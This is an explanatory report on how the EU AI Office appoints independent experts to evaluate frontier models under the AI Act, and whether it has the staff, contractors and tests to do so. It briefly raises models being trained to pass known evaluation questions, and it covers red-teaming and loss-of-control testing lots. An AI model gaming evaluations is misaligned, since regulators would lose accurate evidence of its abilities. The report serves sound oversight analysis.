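CCIA Europe objected to appointing panel members as evaluators because a member who had helped warn the Commission about a model might then test it. It also argued that the Act does not give the panel the task of conducting evaluations. That legal objection fails because Article 92(2) expressly allows the Commission to appoint experts from the panel. The concern about impartiality is more serious, but the Commission could address it by not appointing members who had worked on the warning.

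#### The independence test

Experts must be independent of every provider of AI systems or general-purpose models. When judging independence, the Commission must consider whether an expert shares owners, managers, staff or resources with a provider, and whether the expert has evaluated models for the Commission before. It must also consider the expert's contracts with any provider over at least the previous 12 months, though a recent contract does not automatically disqualify an expert.

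Anthropic, for example, pays the consulting firm Accenture to place evaluators inside Anthropic, which itself says that pooled or government funding would be better (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*). That contract would count heavily against Accenture if the Commission considered the firm for an evaluation of a Claude model. It would also count in an evaluation of an OpenAI model, because the test covers contracts with any provider.

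Uuk considered the draft criteria weaker than those of comparable EU agencies. The European Medicines Agency restricts experts who have worked for the pharmaceutical industry in the past three years, and its rules also cover unpaid advice and lectures organised by companies. The European Food Safety Authority requires experts to disclose their interests from the past five years, including investments and research funding, though this disclosure rule is not directly comparable with a restriction on recent employment. Both agencies publish their experts' declarations.

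Yet Uuk proposed phasing in strict rules, because few people can evaluate the most advanced models and many of them work for the companies that build them. Until 2 August 2028, experts could come straight from a provider, as long as they had no current ties. After that date, a conflict of interest with any provider in the previous 12 months would exclude an expert. For the two years before those 12 months, the Commission would consider only ties to the company under evaluation. Experts would also have to wait 12 months after an appointment before joining a provider.

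The Commission adopted neither the grace period nor the stricter rules. It has discretion over recent ties, now and after 2028, and the Implementing Regulation sets no waiting period for experts who want to join a provider afterwards. The Commission did add a declaration of interests, which Uuk had found missing from the draft.

#### Confidentiality and objections

Experts must keep what they learn confidential, and the Commission must assess their security arrangements before appointing them. CCIA Europe wanted strict security requirements and a duty to delete data at the end of the contract. The final text partly meets these requests by applying Article 78(2) of the Act to experts. Article 78(2) lets authorities request only data they strictly need, and requires them to protect it against cyberattack and delete it once they no longer need it.

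CCIA also worried that one expert might test the models of several competitors and carry secrets between them. The Commission did not forbid experts from testing competitors' models, but it must consider their earlier appointments.

The association had more success with its complaint that providers could not formally object to an expert. A provider may now submit "reasoned observations" if it believes an expert lacks the required expertise or independence, for instance because the expert has advised a rival. But an objection does not suspend the evaluation, and it gives the Commission grounds to end the appointment only if it "manifestly and unequivocally" proves that the expert lacks either quality.

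The Commission may also end an appointment if a change in circumstances casts serious doubt on the expert's independence, or if the expert fails to protect confidential information. Uuk had wanted the Commission to be required to end an appointment once the expert's independence was compromised, but the final text makes this optional.

### Publication of the results

Uuk asked the Commission to publish a summary of each evaluation, without trade secrets but detailed enough for the public to understand the outcome. The final text does not require this. The Commission may still publish its findings, within the Act's confidentiality rules.

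A published summary can leave out much of the evidence behind it. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the nonprofit METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR had the right to say that material had been redacted and whether its findings depended on it. The Implementing Regulation gives experts working for the Commission no comparable right.

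## Does the AI Office have the people and tools to evaluate frontier models?

The AI Office probably has enough people to evaluate a few frontier models each year, but not to test every major release. In July 2026, its AI safety unit had 38 people, and outside contractors were building tests for the Office. Critics want the Commission to hire many more supervisors.

### How many people work there

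Published counts of the AI Office's staff range from 34 to 145, mostly because some cover a single unit and others the whole office. The two units that matter most for Article 92 are the AI safety unit, which deals with the risks of the most advanced models, and the regulation and compliance unit, which enforces the rules more broadly.

The earliest staff count for 2026 comes from Commissioner Henna Virkkunen's answer to a member of the European Parliament, reported in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* (Pisonero Hernández). *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) gives figures from Commission officials, who probably also supplied those in *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* (Politis). *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) gives another count,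 and *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) summarises a New York Times article that gives one more.

| Date (2026) | Staff | What the figure covers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late spring | More than 140 | Whole office | Pisonero Hernández |
| Late spring | Over 40 | AI safety unit | Pisonero Hernández |
| July | 36 | Unit that evaluates models | Stan |
| July | 145 | Whole office | Soares |
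| July | 38 | AI safety unit | Soares |
| July | 34 | Regulation and compliance unit | Soares |
| July | 71 | Both units together | Politis |
| September | About 40 | AI safety unit | Uuk |

The figures of 36, 38 and "about 40" probably all refer to the safety unit's total staff, and could differ because of arrivals, departures and rounding. None of them counts only the people who test models. Virkkunen said most of the unit's staff have technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity, but they presumably also read providers' reports and hold talks with providers.

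More staff should arrive in 2027. According to Soares, the Commission has proposed 38 additional posts, but they depend on the EU's 2027 budget. Politis likewise expects about 40 positions to open in the two units during 2027. The Associated Press story *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* (McNeil, 2026) instead presented the 38 people as a team that the EU had just rolled out.

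If the AI Office hires more staff, some of them will do work other than evaluating models. *EU's AI Office seeks over 50 staff to support centralized operations* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reports that in November 2025 the office was planning to hire 53 people to centralise enforcement and run a regulatory sandbox, a supervised space for trying out AI products. The Digital Omnibus has since made the office responsible for many AI systems, in addition to the models they are built on.

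### The criticism

The best-known staffing target comes from a report by the think tank Pour Demain. According to *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026), the report found the office's projected staffing and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. In December 2024, Axel Voss, a German MEP, had argued that the safety and compliance units alone needed at least 200 people.

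If the Commission fills every post it expects in 2027, the two units will have about 110 people, more than two-thirds of Pour Demain's target and just over half of Voss's. Both targets are hard to judge because the Commission has yet to announce an evaluation and nobody knows how many people one will require.

In the summer, researchers and civil society organisations sent an open letter to Virkkunen and Commission president Ursula von der Leyen. AI Founders' *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026) counts eight think tanks and dozens of experts among the signatories and attributes the target of 160 to them too. Soares' account of what appears to be the same letter focuses on the signatories' call for the Commission to use its powers "with confidence and resolve" and to impose fines where appropriate.

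MEPs have complained about speed as well as numbers. Uuk reports that Voss said in the autumn that enforcement was "not on the level" he would like and that the Commission's working methods did not suit such a fast-changing technology. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reports that Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face from a company blog post. But Reuters reported that OpenAI had told the Commission before going public. If so, Benifei was wrong about how the Commission found out, though he could still fairly ask what it did with the warning.

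### Why hiring is slow

In autumn 2025, Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* described the obstacles to hiring. Advertised salaries ran from about $55,000 to $120,000, lightly taxed, while technical staff at leading AI companies could easily earn more than $1 million. Commission staff must be EU citizens, and there is informal pressure to balance hires across the 27 member states. Siddhi Pal, a researcher at the think tank Interface, said the pool of European AI talent was already very small. Hiring took several months, and some candidates accepted other jobs while they waited.

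The office then had more than 125 staff and planned to add 35 by the end of 2025, for a total of about 160. It had 145 the following July. It had also not yet found a lead scientific adviser, although applications had closed in December 2024. The Commission has since appointed Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at Oxford.

Even so, the office has attracted some strong candidates. The safety unit's first member, Jan Brauner, came from Oxford and the research organisation RAND, and others came from Google and the UK's AI Security Institute. Pay therefore does not deter everyone, but the citizenship rule excludes some people however much they want to join.

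### The British comparison

The UK institute has grown faster than the AI Office. Transformer reported that the institute employed around 250 people in August 2025, about 90 of them technical staff. It began with £100 million, more than double the AI Office's €46.5 million. It can pay more than the ordinary civil service and hire people of nearly any nationality for many technical roles. At least two members of the AI Office moved to the institute in 2025.

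These figures are more than a year old, and the two bodies do different jobs. The institute studies advanced AI and doesn't enforce any law, while the AI Office also handles complaints, writes guidance and promotes innovation. The fairest comparison is between the institute's roughly 90 technical staff and the AI Office's safety unit, which had fewer than half as many people a year later.

The UK institute's weakness is that it depends on companies' consent. Martino Lena notes in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (2026) that Anthropic did not give the institute access to the model Mythos 5.1 before release. The Commission can order access and fine a provider that refuses, but its legal right may begin only once a model is on the EU market, whereas voluntary access can begin before release.

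### Mythos before August 2026

The EU had no right of access to an earlier version of Mythos when the model raised fears about cybersecurity in spring 2026. MEPs debated it in committee on 6 May, said that EU rules could not deal with such models, and called on the Commission to act urgently (Agence Europe's *MEPs warn that EU rules are inadequate to deal with AI models*). Two weeks later, the main political groups warned in plenary about relying on foreign companies for advanced AI and asked for investment in European alternatives (Agence Europe's *European Parliament calls on EU to invest in developing European alternatives*).

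Virkkunen gave her staffing figures in reply to Piotr Müller, a Polish MEP who had asked whether the EU had the technical capacity to enforce its rules on advanced models. She added that requests for information and, "where necessary, access to models" would become mandatory from August; until then, compliance was voluntary.

Anthropic did offer access to Mythos, but according to Pisonero Hernández the offer went to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. ENISA advises the Commission department that contains the AI Office, and access could have helped it prepare Europe's defences. But ENISA does not enforce the AI Act, so the offer was no substitute for an evaluation of whether Anthropic had met its duties. In a similar case today, the Commission could itself choose the testers and decide how deep their access went, provided the model was on the EU market.

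### Outside help

Besides its own staff, the office can draw on ENISA and the scientific panel, whose 60 members advise on evaluation methods. Abate's job includes supporting model testing. The largest known source of technical help is a set of contracts that the Commission put out to tender in May 2025. The contracts are worth €9 million, according to MLex's *Contract for systemic risks under AI Act issued by EU Commission* (2025).

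The tender notice, European Commission's *Artificial Intelligence Act*, refers to Article 92 and divides the work into six lots. Five cover particular risks:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats
- cyber offence
- loss of control
- harmful manipulation
- sociotechnical risks

The sixth lot is for software and cloud infrastructure to test models as agents, which carry out tasks over many steps.

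For each risk, contractors and the office work out how a model could cause harm and at what point the danger becomes unacceptable. The contractors then build tests that only the Commission holds. A provider that knew the questions could train its model to pass. The office can also order complex work such as red-teaming, where testers try to make a model misbehave, and uplift studies, which measure how much a model helps people do something harmful.

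The nonprofit FAR.AI announced in *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (2026) that it would lead the CBRN work for three years. Its partners are SecureBio, which specialises in biological threats, and SaferAI, which models AI risks. SecureBio (2026) says it will contribute its Virology Capabilities Test, write tests for scenarios that existing ones miss, and compare models' scores with those of human experts. FAR.AI will also do red-teaming for the manipulation lot, and the consultancy Technopolis Group won the sociotechnical work.

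The contracts give the office skills it would struggle to recruit, but the sum is modest. An even split would give each lot €1.5 million, or €500,000 a year for three years, which is roughly what five people at the top of the office's advertised pay range would earn. The contractors also started late. FAR.AI and SecureBio announced their selection in February 2026, nine months after the tender opened and six months before the evaluation power began.

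Hiring experts for a particular evaluation is another option, but Christoph points out that few are qualified to assess frontier models, and those with ties to providers may fail the independence test. In summer 2026, the European Commission was still working out what qualifications to expect of external evaluators and invited specialists to a workshop on the requirements.

### Fast releases and slow tests

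Google DeepMind released Gemini 4 Neon on 18 November 2026, its fourth model in seven weeks. If a single team spent the Code of Practice's 20 business days on each of those models, it would need 16 weeks to test all four.

The legal steps also take time. The office sent its first requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, and in early December it was still assessing replies from OpenAI and Anthropic.

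A provider could therefore replace a model before the Commission finished testing it. Some findings would remain useful, because a company may use the same safeguards and risk procedures for several models in a row. Findings about a model's abilities would become outdated sooner, because a test showing that one model cannot help build a weapon is weak evidence that its successor cannot.

But Article 92 doesn't require the Commission to test every model. Chloé Touzet, policy lead at SaferAI, told Soares that the office should focus its staff on the few providers with the most capable models. She suggested starting with areas such as cyber risks, without neglecting biological risks or loss of control just because no visible accident has happened yet. SaferAI helped organise the open letter and works on the CBRN contract, so it has an interest in an active testing programme, but her advice is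 sensible given how few people the office has.

Six METR employees have access to Anthropic's internal tools under a voluntary arrangement. Three teams of that size would need 18 people, about half of the AI Office's safety unit, leaving the rest for talks with providers and other work. By this rough estimate, the office could run a few evaluations at once, particularly if contractors supplied the tests.

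The Commission has focused on a few prominent cases before. Christoph writes that under the Digital Services Act it opened proceedings against X within months, and that other platforms began to take the rules more seriously even though it imposed no fines in the first year. However, the team enforcing that act was larger than the AI Office's and could draw on years of experience in competition law.

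The European Commission says in *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* that the AI Office has established the "structures and competencies" it needs. The office gained some practical experience in July 2025, when it was one of three members of an international network of AI safety institutes to run cybersecurity tests on AI agents (European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise of the International Network* (2025)). It has not yet had to test a model whose provider disputes every step, which is harder than testing alongside friendly institutes.

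### Proposals to build capacity

Hungary has proposed placing EU safety teams inside frontier laboratories, according to Martino Lena. Permanent teams would know the models and the staff before anything went wrong, and would not have to start afresh with each release. They would also be expensive. Placing six people in each of five companies would take 30 staff, most of the current safety unit. The Commission probably could not impose permanent teams under Article 92, because an access decision must state its purpose and reasons and set a period for access. They would need the companies' consent or a new law. The Hungarian minister Zoltán Tanács has also called for an international agreement on safe AI development (Bede (2026), in *Tanács Zoltán*).

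Sharing the work with other governments would let the office do more with the same staff. Von der Leyen called in September for international collaboration on testing frontier models and said she would invite the main laboratories for talks, according to The News International's *EU steps up AI safety push with frontier labs talks* (2026). Virkkunen has asked for closer cooperation among national AI safety organisations.

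Martino Lena wants the office to publish a taxonomy, or standard list, of the points in a model's life where its provider has to make a judgement that science alone cannot settle. Providers would state what they decided at each point and why. OpenAI made one such judgement when it tested GPT-6 Astra for dangerous abilities. It counted the model's refusals as successes, on the assumption that the model could have done the tasks it refused. This guards against underestimating the model's abilities, but a company that counted refusals as failures would report lower scores for the same behaviour.

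If providers reported these choices in a common format, the office could compare companies and pick out the unusual ones for closer testing. The taxonomy would need far fewer people than embedded teams, and Martino Lena suggests introducing it in the next revision of the Code of Practice. But the Code is voluntary, and a provider could still describe its choices selectively, so the office would need to test some models itself to check the descriptions.
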